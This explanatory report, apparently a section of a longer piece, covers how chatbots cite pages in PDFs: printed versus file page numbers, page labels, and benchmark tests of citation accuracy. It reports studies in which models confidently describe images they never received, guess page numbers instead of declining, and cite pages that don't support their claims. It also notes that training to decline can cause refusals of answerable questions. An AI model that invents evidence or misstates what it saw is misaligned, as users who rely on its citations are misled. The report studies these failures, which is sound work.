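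Other companies' models had the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with questions about images they had never been given, in 20 subject categories. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time, supplying details such as licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues warn that when an upload fails, a model can likewise describe an imaginary image instead of reporting that nothing arrived.

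Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) ran the test closest to using an uploaded PDF in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They made 689 questions about long documents unanswerable, for example by hiding pages, changing figures or adding captions that contradicted the evidence. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined 2.0 percent of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 17.0 percent. When the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 53.5 and 71.2 percent, respectively.

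The warnings lowered accuracy only slightly. GPT-5's score on the answerable questions fell from 62.9 to 61.2 percent, and Claude's from 67.3 to 64.6 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step, without a warning, didn't help. These results are fairly good evidence that users should explicitly tell a chatbot to decline when it can't see the page, though the study didn't test requests for page numbers.

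Claude was much better at noticing missing evidence than contradictory evidence. In one set of runs with the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it declined to answer 86.4 percent of the questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, but only 37.6 percent of those with contradictory evidence. A chatbot may therefore be more likely to admit that page 224 is missing than to notice that an extraction error has garbled the figure on that page.

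Developers have since replaced all the models tested, so these results don't show how often Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would answer a question about a missing page.

### Why a guess can score better than a refusal

If a test gives one point for the correct page and nothing for a wrong page or a refusal, a model will score higher on average by guessing than by declining. A random guess among the 26 pages of the breakfast article will be right only about 4 percent of the time, but declining always scores zero. Developers who train a model to raise such a score will teach it to invent page numbers.

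If a test deducts one point for each wrong page, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a three-point deduction, the guess has to be more than 75 percent likely to be right. Many tests have no such deduction, and Madhusudhan and colleagues criticise the usual practice of assuming that every question has an answer, because it pushes models to respond every time. User ratings could also push models to respond, because a refusal is disappointing straight away, whereas an invented page number looks helpful until someone checks the PDF.

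An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. OpenAI reported results without web access on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

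Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, in October 2026. Its net score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but not refusals. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, had the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Claude answered 79 percent correctly, so it answered about 12 percent wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore above 50 percent. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A model that knows little can also have a low rate if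 it declines most of the questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8 percent.

AA-Omniscience tests models on facts from their training, without uploaded documents, so a model's hallucination rate doesn't measure how likely it is to invent a page number. The results do show that a leading model may still guess instead of declining to answer when it lacks the information.

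Training a model to decline more often can also make it refuse questions it could answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each training question with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and taught ten openly available models to decline unless the image was right. Before training, the models answered as if the evidence were there in 45 to 88 percent of the cases with blank or wrong images. Afterwards they did so in 3 to 18 percent, mostly when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one. But one of the models, which the researchers trained four times, also refused between 3.5 and 25 percent of the questions that came with the right image. If training on page numbers had a similar effect, the student would see fewer invented page numbers but more refusals for articles whose page numbers the chatbot could read.

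## Why do chatbots give the PDF page instead of the printed journal page?

If the student asks where the breakfast article reports the rise in attendance and the chatbot answers "page 9", it has probably used the only page number it had. Software can find the page index of any PDF page by counting, even if the page is blank. The printed page number, 224, may exist only as three digits in the header or footer, so the model has to be given those digits and recognise them as a page number.

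Software also needs a page's position in the file to open the PDF in the right place. As Wyatt notes, a web link to a particular PDF page uses this position, counted from 1. A chatbot with clickable citations therefore needs the number 9 for its link, even though the student's footnote should give page 224.

### How the two numberings come apart

Many journals number their pages continuously through a volume, so most articles don't start on page 1. In *The page number of the link pointing to the pdf*, a forum thread about the reference manager Zotero, a user described exporting notes from a 1984 article by Jannasch and Wirsen. The same page appeared as 282, its number in the journal, and as 2, its position in the PDF.

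Books often number the preface and table of contents in roman numerals, then start the main text at page 1. An old Apache OpenOffice bug report, *PDF writer doesn't write logical page numbers*, describes a chapter printed on pages 91 to 104. To export it, the user had to select pages 105 to 118, presumably because 14 pages of front matter came first. The exported PDF then numbered the pages 1 to 14, so the chapter's first page was 91 in print, 105 when selected for export and 1 in the new PDF.

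Some differences between PDF and printed page numbers arise in the middle of a document. Older books often have photographs on plates, which are separate pages not counted in the printed numbering. A scan of a bound volume may capture two facing pages in each image, so one PDF page contains two printed pages.

Page numbers in a preprint, the version that authors post before a journal publishes the article, usually can't be converted to journal page numbers, because the pages start at 1 and break in different places from the journal's. If the student had uploaded a preprint of the breakfast article, the attendance figure might be on page 14, and the student couldn't calculate from that that the journal printed it on page 224. The student would have to find the passage in the published version. An article that has an article number instead of a page range has no official page number to convert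 to.

### Converting one number into the other

When the PDF contains every page of the article in order, one page at a time, the conversion is simple:

printed page = page index − index of the article's first page + first printed page

The breakfast article starts on the second page of the file, after the cover sheet, and its first printed page is 217. The attendance figure is on the ninth page of the file, so its printed page is 9 − 2 + 217 = 224.

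The last two numbers stay the same throughout the article, so the student can combine them into one offset, 217 − 2 = 215. Adding 215 to a page index gives the printed page, and subtracting 215 does the reverse. The offset depends on the file. In a copy without the cover sheet, it would be 216, and the attendance figure would be on the eighth page.

One offset is not enough if the article contains unnumbered pages. Suppose the journal had inserted two pages of photographs after page 220. The attendance figure would then be on the eleventh page of the file, and the formula would give 11 − 2 + 217 = 226. The student would need a new starting point after the photographs. Printed page 221 would be the eighth page of the file, so the correct calculation would be 11 − 8 + 221 = 224.

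*Incorrect page navigation when PDF contains non-numeric or empty page labels* describes a Zotero user who had this problem with a scanned book. The book had ten unnumbered pages of images, and entering page 100 in Zotero led to page 90. The numbers would still have matched before the first image, so a reader who tested only an early page would have missed the problem.

Two-page scans need a different formula because the printed number rises by two with each PDF page. If the breakfast article's second PDF page showed printed pages 216 and 217 side by side, the sixth would show 224 and 225. Adding the ordinary offset to 6 would give 221. The right formula only narrows the answer to two pages, so someone has to look at the image to see which one contains the claim.

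The student can quickly check the offset against the last page. The breakfast PDF has 27 pages, and 27 + 215 = 242, the article's last page. With the two pages of photographs, the file would have 29 pages and the sum would be 244, two pages too high. A mismatch like this means that one offset won't work for the whole file.

### Page labels store the conversion in the file

The PDF standard has a built-in way to record printed numbers. A PDF can divide its pages into ranges, and each range can have its own numbering style, starting number and prefix. The styles are Arabic numerals, upper- or lowercase roman numerals, and upper- or lowercase letters. For the breakfast article, two ranges would be enough:

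| Range starts at | Style | Starting number | Prefix | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index 0 (the cover sheet) | None | None | "Cover" | Cover |
| Index 1 | Arabic numerals | 217 | None | 217 to 242 |

Software finds a page's label by applying the conversion formula to the range that contains the page. For example, pypdf, a widely used Python library for reading PDFs, takes the page's index, subtracts the index at which the range starts, and adds the range's starting number. The standard counts from 0, so the attendance page has index 8 and its label is 8 − 1 + 217 = 224. Unnumbered photographs would not be a problem, because a new range could begin after them.

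Page labels can help a chatbot only if the software reads them separately, because they are stored as data in the PDF and don't appear in the page's image or printed text.

Many PDFs have no page labels. Wyatt tested five popular programs that convert Microsoft Word documents to PDF, along with LibreOffice and Apple Pages, and none exported the labels. LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and physics, can generate them. Labels are also easy to add afterwards. The PDF Association took less than a minute to label the 1,000-plus pages of its edition of the PDF standard, with separate labels for the covers, the roman-numbered front matter, the main text and the errata.

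Labels can also be wrong. If the library database had added its cover sheet without adjusting the ranges, every label would be one page off. The cover sheet would be labeled 217, and the page with the attendance figure would be labeled 225. A chatbot that relied on the labels would give the student a plausible but incorrect page.

PDF libraries differ in what they return when a file has no page labels. PDF.js, the viewer built into Firefox, returns "null", according to a code comment on a Debian mailing list, so a developer can tell that the labels are missing. pypdf returns the page's position in the file, counted from 1. For an unlabelled copy of the breakfast article, it would return "9" for the attendance page, in the same form as a real label. A developer who stored that value as the printed page number would give users the wrong number without any error message.

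### Viewers disagree about labels

A student who opens the PDF to check a citation may see the page index, the page label or both, depending on the viewer. In July 2024 the PDF Association tested whether typing "iv" into popular desktop viewers opened the fourth page of a labelled file. The page opened in nine of them, including Adobe Acrobat, Apple Preview, Firefox and Foxit. Wyatt reports that several US states now require Arabic numerals in documents because software supports page labels poorly.

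Firefox ignored page labels until version 52. Before then, a user named david.smitmanis complained in *pdf.js doesn't show non-standard page numbering* that the viewer's numbers didn't match the numbers printed in documents such as theses. After Firefox started displaying the labels, another user, blakewolf, complained in *PDF viewer showing wrong page number* that a PDF no longer started on page 1. A commenter explained that the viewer was showing the labels as intended, and the report was closed as invalid. Both users complained because the viewer had only one box for the page number and they expected different numbers in it.

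The page numbers shown in a PDF viewer, which Anthropic advises using when asking Claude about particular pages, can differ from those in Claude's structured citations. If the breakfast PDF has page labels, Acrobat may show 224 for the attendance page, whereas Claude's citation would give 9.

Some viewers accept either the printed page number or the PDF page number. If no label matches what the user types, they treat it as a page index, so 9 and 224 would both open the attendance page in a labelled copy of the breakfast article. In a labelled copy of an article printed on pages 5 to 30, typing 9 would open the page labelled 9 instead of the ninth page of the PDF.

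Reference managers can also display page labels incorrectly. In *Zotero not picking up page labels in attachment PDF*, a user had a 32-page file with labels that pypdf, Adobe Reader and Preview all read correctly, but Zotero showed dashes for the first 13 pages and started at 1 on the fourteenth. In *Zotero 8's PDF reader incorrectly renders custom page numbers in multi-section document*, another user suspected that Zotero was inferring the numbers from the pages' content instead of using the labels set in Acrobat. A student who compares a chatbot's page number with Zotero's may therefore find a mismatch even when the chatbot is right.

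### Errors of one page

A small mistake in counting leads to a neighbouring page, which is often about the same subject. These are the results for the attendance figure:

| Mistake | Calculation | Printed page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 − 2 + 217 | 224 |
| Using an index counted from 0 | 8 − 2 + 217 | 223 |
| Using Anthropic's end page, which the range excludes | 10 − 2 + 217 | 225 |
| Forgetting the cover sheet | 9 − 1 + 217 | 225 |
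| Counting from 0 and forgetting the cover sheet | 8 − 1 + 217 | 224 |

The last row gives the right answer because the two mistakes cancel out. A developer who tested the software only on files with one cover sheet would find nothing wrong. On a copy without the cover sheet, the same software would give 7 − 1 + 217 = 223.

Software often counts from 0. In an example from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, the first page of a paper is numbered 0. A model that received these numbers could cite "page 8" for the ninth page of the breakfast article, and nothing in the reply would show where the count began.

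A developer asked in *Can LangChain figure out PDF Page Numbers?* why the page numbers were sometimes right and sometimes off by one or two. Counting from 0 would make every number one too low, so it can't be the whole explanation. The developer suspected that the software was cutting the text in odd places, which fits an error that affects only some of the page numbers.

The conversion can also be off by one page. In *Annotations of Book Sections no longer displaying correct pagination?*, a Zotero user guessed that an add-on called Zotfile found the printed page of a highlighted passage by adding the passage's position in the PDF to the chapter's first page number. For a copy of the breakfast article with no cover sheet, this would give 8 + 217 = 225, which is one page too high. The method works only if the add-on counts the first PDF page as 0.

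### When the model can see the printed number

A model can sometimes calculate the printed page number instead of copying it from the page. The first page of a journal article often gives the full page range, such as 217–242, so a model that reads the range and counts the pages correctly has enough information to calculate the number.

In *Obtaining correct PDF page number in the response using GPTs*, platypus got ChatGPT to give the printed number but thought this "doesn't really help", because the number didn't match the page's position in the PDF. The student would have been pleased with the same answer. A chatbot can't determine which number the user wants unless the conversation shows what it is for.

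A chatbot may also give both kinds of page number in one answer. The opening page of an article or a page filled by a large table may have no printed number, so a model that copies the number from the footer of one page may have to count pages to cite another. In the breakfast article, the third finding is on printed page 230, the fifteenth page of the file. If the chatbot cited "pages 224 and 15" for two of the findings, the student would notice that 15 can't be a printed page number in this article.

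If the journal had printed the article on pages 5 to 30, the same two findings would be on printed pages 12 and 18, and the mixed answer would be "pages 12 and 15". Both numbers fall within the article's range, so the student would see the first finding on page 12, trust the numbering, and look for the second on the wrong page.

A page number in a user's question can also be ambiguous. *DocLens* (2025) describes a system that searches long documents. Its prompt instructs the model that "Page 2" usually means the page with 2 printed on it, which could be the third page of the file if there is a cover, and that it should convert the number. But the system lists relevant pages by their position in the file, so a developer who showed that list to the user unchanged would answer a question about printed page 2 with a reference to page 3.

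Developers have a good reason to give models the page index. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) reports that placing a page index before each page image raised a model's score on MMLBD-C, a test of questions about long documents, by 2.8 points. The score improved only when the indices were also present during training. The experiment didn't measure which page number the model would cite, but a model given the index "9" before an image and the printed number "224" in small type at the bottom could easily answer 9.

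### Benchmarks count pages in the file

Tests of page citations don't show whether a model can give the printed page number. CiteVQA, for example, scores only the page's position in the file. Ma and colleagues' prompts for single-document and multi-document questions both include an instruction to ignore the original page numbers.

Using page indices in CiteVQA is sensible because the test includes PDFs from many publishers, and every file has page indices while some have no printed page numbers. But a developer who trained a model to do well on CiteVQA would teach it to ignore the printed page number, which the student needs.

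Other benchmarks also identify pages by their position in the file. *PageRecall* (2026), which tests questions about scientific papers, scores citations by the physical page of the PDF. *SCoPE VLM* (2025) includes a prompt for labelling evidence pages in datasets that lack such labels, and the prompt numbers the page images from 0. If a developer compared those numbers with answers counted from 1, every correct citation would look wrong by one page.

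*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,124 questions about 273 documents, comes closest to testing printed page numbers. Its prompt asks the model for the page's position in the file and, separately, the number printed on the page, but the scoring checks only the position.

I found no direct test of whether chatbots give the correct printed page number, so how often they would get 224 right is unknown. Feng and colleagues already ask for the printed number, so they would only need an answer key with those numbers to score the responses. A useful test would include cover sheets, plates and articles with low page numbers, because documents whose PDF and printed page numbers match would not reveal the problem.

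### Getting the printed number

Without such a test, the best guide to choosing a remedy is where each one gets its number.

The student can ask for both numbers with a request such as "For each finding, give the number printed on the page and the page's position in the PDF, counting the first page of the file as 1. If you can't see a printed number, tell me." This prevents the chatbot from presenting one kind of number as the other, and it exposes some errors. In the breakfast article, the two numbers should always differ by 215. If the chatbot gives 224 and 9 for one finding but 230 and 14 for another, the second pair differs by 216, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

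Matching PDF and printed page numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the model may have read only one and calculated the other from it. An error in the first would then carry over to the second. Asking for both numbers also can't help if the software removed all the page information before the model received the text.

The student can instead supply the offset by telling the chatbot that the article starts on the second page of the PDF, which is printed page 217. This works even if the printed numbers are illegible or missing from the extracted text, as long as the model knows where each page begins. However, the model may add the offset to a number it has already read from the footer. Here that would give 439, an obvious mistake. For the article on pages 5 to 30, the offset is only 3, so printed page 12 would become 15, which is harder to notice because it is also within the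 article's range.

It is safer to ask the chatbot only for the PDF page and add the offset by hand. Developers who use Anthropic's structured citations can automate this, because the start page in those citations is always a page index counted from 1. They would need a separate offset for each file, and more than one for a file with plates. With the right offset, the conversion would be exact, but it couldn't correct a citation to the wrong passage.

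Developers who build their own retrieval software can store the printed page number with each chunk of text. Many systems already store the page index. *Page-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for EvalLLM 2026* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about French PDFs, in which no chunk crosses a page boundary, so each chunk needs only one page number. Adding the printed number as a second field would let the software open the file at page 9 and show the user "p. 224".

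LlamaIndex's *Get References from PDFs*, a guide to another developer toolkit, shows how a stored label ends up in the answer. In its example, the user asks how COVID-19 affected the ride-hailing company Lyft and requests a page reference after each statement. The search returned three chunks from the company's annual report, labelled 6, 56 and 18. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote ten statements, citing page 6 for eight and page 18 for the other two.

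The statement that new variants had caused many businesses to delay employees' return to the office is attributed to page 6, but it appears in the chunk labelled 56. It may also appear on page 6, since the guide shows only the beginning of each chunk and annual reports repeat text. Either way, the model can still attach a correctly stored label to the wrong claim.

The PDF must also contain page labels. A developer who posted in *How can I debug / influence the* found that the labels for one PDF were empty, although the same software worked on others, and had to fill them in by hand. When a file has no labels, pypdf returns the page index instead of an empty field, so developers should check whether the file has labels before treating the value as a printed page number.

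When there are no labels, software can try to read the numbers from the pages. LlamaIndex's *Extract Printed Page Numbers* describes an option that looks for text such as "Page 1 of 10" or "- 5 -" and adds it to the output. LlamaIndex recommends it for academic papers and legal documents, among other uses. This detection can fail on an unusual layout. In *Incorrect page numbers in annotations*, a Zotero user reported that Zotero missed the page numbers in book chapters from Oxford University Press, which prints them on the left side of the page.

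For a single article, the student doesn't need this software. In a few seconds, they can open the ninth page, read the number in the footer, and check whether the attendance figure is there. Stored labels are more useful for a law firm or library with thousands of files, where nobody can work out an offset for each one.

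## How often do chatbots cite the wrong page?

Two large tests of page citations gave very different results. In a May 2026 test, the best models cited about nine in ten of the pages they should have. In a September 2026 test, about four in ten page citations were wrong, even though two of the models were also in the May test. The tests used different documents and measured different things, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

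### How many of the right pages do models find?

For CiteVQA, the May test, Ma and colleagues took 711 PDFs from the public web, 451 in English and 260 in Chinese, in seven fields including finance, law and medicine. The files average 40.6 pages, although half have 30 pages or fewer. The model received one document for 987 of the 1,897 questions and several for the rest. When it received several, sometimes only one contained the evidence.

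These are the results for eight of the 20 models. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Page recall | Answer score (of 100) | Strict score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3% | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 71.5 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.8% | 72.3 | 22.5 |
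| Qwen3.6-Plus | 49.9% | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.9% | 62.2 | 8.2 |

GPT-5.4 missed about one in six of the crucial evidence pages. Qwen3-VL-235B, which had the highest strict score of the openly available models, missed more than two in five. Ma and colleagues ran the GPT models at their highest reasoning effort and Gemini at its maximum thinking setting, so a consumer app on default settings may do worse.

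Gemini 3 Flash found more of the evidence pages than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 33.7 percent of the boxes it drew matched a piece of evidence, compared with 59.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ma and colleagues didn't calculate precision for pages, so their results show how many of the right pages a model found, but not how many of the pages it cited were wrong.

Ma and colleagues define the precision of the boxes as the share that match a piece of evidence. But according to *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), which reused 719 of the single-document questions, the software released with CiteVQA divides the number of pieces of evidence found by the number of boxes drawn. If a model drew two boxes and both matched the same table, its precision would be 100 percent by the definition but 50 percent by the software.

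### Good answers with the wrong evidence

For the strict score, an AI judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, grades the answer from 0 to 5, then grades how well the cited evidence supports it on the same scale. A reply passes if its answer gets at least 4 and either its evidence gets at least 4 or the model's boxes match at least 60 percent of the crucial pieces. A box matches if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

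The rule is more lenient than its name suggests, because a citation to a page outside the answer key can pass if the judge rates the page as supporting the answer. On a sample of 200 replies, the judge's grades were close to those of human experts, though slightly higher for evidence. For GPT-5.4, the judge's evidence grades averaged 3.08 and the experts' averaged 2.92.

GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score of all the models, but its strict score was 28 points lower. The drop was only 10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 68 for Qwen3.6-Plus, which answered almost as well as the other two. A user who checked only the answers would have thought the three models were about equally good.

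The gap between the two scores is not exactly the share of questions with a good answer and a bad citation, because the strict score is a percentage of questions and the answer score is an average grade converted to a scale of 100. If every answer got a 4, every answer would pass, but the answer score would be only 80.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the failed replies by cause. Depending on the model, 34.8 to 51.7 percent of failures had a good answer but cited the wrong page, cited the wrong part of the right page, or cited nothing. Only 1 to 5 percent came from a badly drawn box around the right evidence. The rest, roughly 43 to 64 percent, had a wrong answer. Wrong pages alone caused fewer failures than the first range suggests, because a citation to the wrong table on the right page would still work as a page reference.

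Scores varied widely by type of document. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a strict score of 85.0 on academic and technical documents, but no model scored above 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard layout of academic papers. The student's breakfast article is therefore one of the easier kinds of document.

### Several documents at once

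With a single document, GPT-5.4 found the right pages about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell behind when the user's question came with several documents:

| Model | One document | Several, one with evidence | Several with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 91.5% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.4% | 50.7% | 50.5% |

The three groups contain different questions, so the extra documents may not explain all of the change. The true page recall with several documents could also be lower than reported. Ma and colleagues' formula compares page numbers without identifying the document each page is in. If their software follows the formula literally, a citation to page 12 of the wrong article would count as correct whenever the evidence was on page 12 of the right one.

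The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, a news report on the test, gives a steeper fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from around 69 to 55 percent, but those figures are for boxes. For a student who needs only the page, the relevant fall is from 88.8 to 81.4 percent.

### Did the test favour Gemini?

Google's models may have had advantages in CiteVQA because Ma and colleagues sent them the PDFs directly through Google's own file service, but gave the other models a picture of each page. GPT-5.4 received full-size pictures, while most of the open models received smaller ones because they can't process as much input. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap between the open and commercial models.

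Gemini 3 Flash also helped build the test. It searched the documents for related facts on different pages and grouped them into packages, which formed the basis of the questions. If Gemini 3 Flash tended to miss a certain kind of evidence, few questions would depend on that evidence. This could be one reason for its high page recall, but nobody has measured the effect.

Experts who reviewed 200 of the questions rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average. That is good reason to think the pages in the answer key support the answers. It doesn't show that the key lists every supporting page, or that the questions are equally hard for every company's models.

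### Page citations in scanned business papers

In September 2026, Qian and colleagues collected the pages that models cited and checked each one, rather than measuring how many of the right pages a model found. They used 150 English business and legal documents with 2,068 pages in total, or about 14 each. These included letters, forms, reports and tables. Many were scanned, and some had handwriting.

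Six models answered questions about these files and had to cite pages. Software then split each reply into pairs of one claim and one cited page. It kept the pairs whose claim contained the expected answer and flagged any of these that cited a page not in the answer key.

| Model | Citations | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 954 | 426 | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 284 | 134 | 47.2% |
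| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,076 | 556 | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,098 | 601 | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,037 | 590 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 139 | 85 | 61.2% |

A company's stronger model didn't always have a lower error rate than its cheaper one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did, but Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Claude Sonnet 5. The GPT models produced far fewer citations of this kind, so their rates are less certain.

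A human audit found that many of the flags were wrong. Two annotators separately reviewed the 914 flags that at least one of several automatic checkers had disputed, seeing only the claim and a picture of the cited page. Qian and colleagues accepted the other 1,554 flags after a spot-check of 50 found no mistakes. Of all 2,468 flags, including 76 from earlier runs, they counted 1,909 (77.4 percent) as real errors. The page supported the claim in 450 cases, and the annotators disagreed on the other 109.

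Qian and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the overall error rate, which their paper doesn't give. The software flagged 2,392 of the 4,588 citations in the table, or 52 percent. If 77.4 percent of those flags were right, about 40 percent of the citations were wrong. The same estimate can't be made for each model, because the 77.4 percent is an average for all six.

The estimate depends on what counts as an error. In 240 of the 1,909 errors, the page supported part of the claim. Excluding these would lower the rate from 40 percent to about 35 percent. The spot-check was also too small to rule out that as many as 7.3 percent of the undisputed flags were wrong, which alone would lower the 40 percent rate to about 38 percent.

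Some mistakes would push the rate up instead. The annotators also checked 76 of the pages that the text search had added to the answer key and agreed that 60.5 percent contained fully equivalent evidence. A citation to one of the others might have been counted as correct without supporting the claim.

The high error rate can't be due to scans alone. In a separate test on legal questions, Qian and colleagues gave the models only text and required them to cite it. 31.4 percent of the citations passed a strict check, and 37.8 percent passed a lenient one.

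### Why are the two results so far apart?

Both tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the difference in results. Gemini 3 Flash had a page recall of 91.8 percent in CiteVQA, yet the software flagged 51.7 percent of its citations in the business papers. Document length doesn't explain the difference either, because the business papers were much shorter than the documents in CiteVQA.

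Both results could be true of the same reply. A chatbot that cites pages 223, 224 and 225 for the rise in attendance has perfect page recall, but two of its three citations are wrong. Qian and colleagues' software counted each page in a list or range as a separate citation, so a reply with a wide range could add several errors to the total. They don't say how many errors came from ranges.

The tests also differ in how often the evidence appears more than once. A business file may repeat a name or date on many pages, which is one reason the software flagged so many good citations. CiteVQA probably has fewer such cases, because Ma and colleagues hid each piece of evidence in turn and dropped the question if a model could still answer every time. If two of the pieces state the same figure, the model can still answer when either one is hidden, so a question about that figure was probably dropped.

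Page numbering could explain some of the errors in the business papers. Ma and colleagues told the models to count from the first page of the file. Qian and colleagues don't say how the models were supposed to number pages, and their paper refers readers to a software repository instead of printing the instructions.

If the fourth page of a scanned report has 2 printed at the foot, a model might cite it as "page 2", and the software would then compare the answer key with the second page of the file. The annotators in the human audit wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would also see the second page. Some of the 40 percent may therefore be correct pages cited by their printed numbers, though a reader who opened the file at page 2 would still be on the wrong page.

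The two groups also judged citations differently. Qian and colleagues required the cited page to support the whole claim. Page recall in CiteVQA requires only that the model cite the right page, even if it draws its box around the wrong table there or gives the wrong answer.

Qian and colleagues' question is the more useful one for a user deciding whether to trust a page number. But their answer is based on short business files, many of them scans, and may be too pessimistic for a journal article with a good text layer. No test of similar size has measured the precision of page citations in such articles.

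### Research papers

The closest evidence comes from a much smaller study. *PageRecall*, also from September 2026, describes one researcher's entry in a competition to answer questions about research papers, using Claude Sonnet 5. The original version of the system used a keyword search to choose four pages from each paper, and the model saw the full text of only those pages. This made it possible to compare what the model did with and without the right page in front of it, in 97 pairs of a question and a paper:

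| Full text of an evidence page | Pairs | Cited the right page | Cited a wrong page | Gave no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 52 | 45 | 3 | 4 |
| Not shown | 45 | 7 | 24 | 14 |

When the model had the right page and gave a citation, the citation was correct in 45 of 48 cases, or 94 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 percent. Without the page, the model was correct in only 7 of 31 cases. All seven involved tables or figures, which it could locate because the prompt listed captions with their page numbers.

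A user of this system would have seen 79 citations, and 52 of them (66 percent) were right. The user couldn't have told from the citations which pages the search had missed. The instructions allowed the model to omit a citation, but it did so in fewer than a third of the cases where it didn't have the page.

The researcher then gave the model each full paper, typically about 19,000 tokens, which fitted easily into its input. The competition's evidence score rose from 0.384 to 0.456 out of 1 on the practice questions. The final system scored 0.441 on the hidden test questions. These scores are low partly because the rules are strict. A citation must identify the right paper, page and type of evidence, and the number of any table or figure. The system also had to find the papers itself among 27,487.

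The scores were also lower because people had written the answer key from particular copies of the papers. In official copies that the system downloaded, a table or figure was on the page listed in the key in 59 of 82 cases (72 percent). In preprints the share was about 41 percent, so a system that read every preprint perfectly would still have lost many points.

In *PageRecall*, Claude Sonnet 5 also checked whether the pages it had cited supported its answers. It read only the extracted text of those pages and judged that they supported 39 of 67 answers. It may have missed support in figures or equations, and the check was not independent because the model was judging its own work.

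On the multiple-choice questions, 15 of the 16 unsupported answers were correct, compared with 22 of the 25 supported ones. Some of these results may have been in the model's training data. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence to the student that the page cited next to it is correct.

### When software chooses the pages

A good model can't make up for a poor search. *Page-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for EvalLLM 2026* reports results on 595 questions about French PDFs, from a challenge that scored both the answers and the cited pages. Five versions of the system used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, but searched the documents differently. The model received up to eight pages and chose which to cite.

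The best version had a recall of 0.40, simple keyword search had 0.30, and the worst version, which searched only by similarity of meaning, had 0.07. The paper doesn't define the scores exactly, but recall of this kind usually means the share of expected pages that appear in the first ten results. By that definition, the best version missed about 60 percent of the expected pages.

Other entrants did better. The average recall in the challenge was 0.46 and the best was 0.71. The best system's top-ranked page was correct about 64 percent of the time, if that score has its usual meaning. These figures reflect both failures to find a page and failures to cite it, so they measure the whole system, not just the model.

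In *AttriSwarm*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they gave models pages chosen by a search for 1,175 of the CiteVQA questions. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The page F1 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, fell from 43.1 percent with ten pages per question to 39.0 percent with 20, even though a longer list is more likely to include the right page.

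Researchers added between 2 and 32 irrelevant pages to some of the questions they gave a small model. As they added more, irrelevant pages made up a larger share of the model's citations, and its answers became less accurate. A small model's results don't reliably predict how ChatGPT would perform, but CiteVQA's results for several documents suggest that larger models can have the same weakness.

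### When the answer key has the wrong page

Every score so far depends on an answer key, and the people and software that write these keys make the same mistakes as chatbots. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked the key for 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a widely used test on long PDFs, and found the wrong pages listed for 12 of them, or 5.5 percent. Some entries gave the printed page number instead of the page index, some were off by one page, and some listed a page that didn't contain the fact.

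An answer key can also omit pages that repeat the evidence. For one question about negative campaigning, the key lists only a chart on page 7, which gives the answer as 92 percent. A chart and a sentence on page 34 give the same figure.

Yuan and colleagues found repeated evidence of this kind in 19.5 percent of the questions in their main sample. It was most common in questions about financial reports, affecting 14 of 26. Claude searched for the repeats, and two people then reviewed a selection of its results. They found some repeats that Claude had missed, so the true share may be closer to 30 percent.

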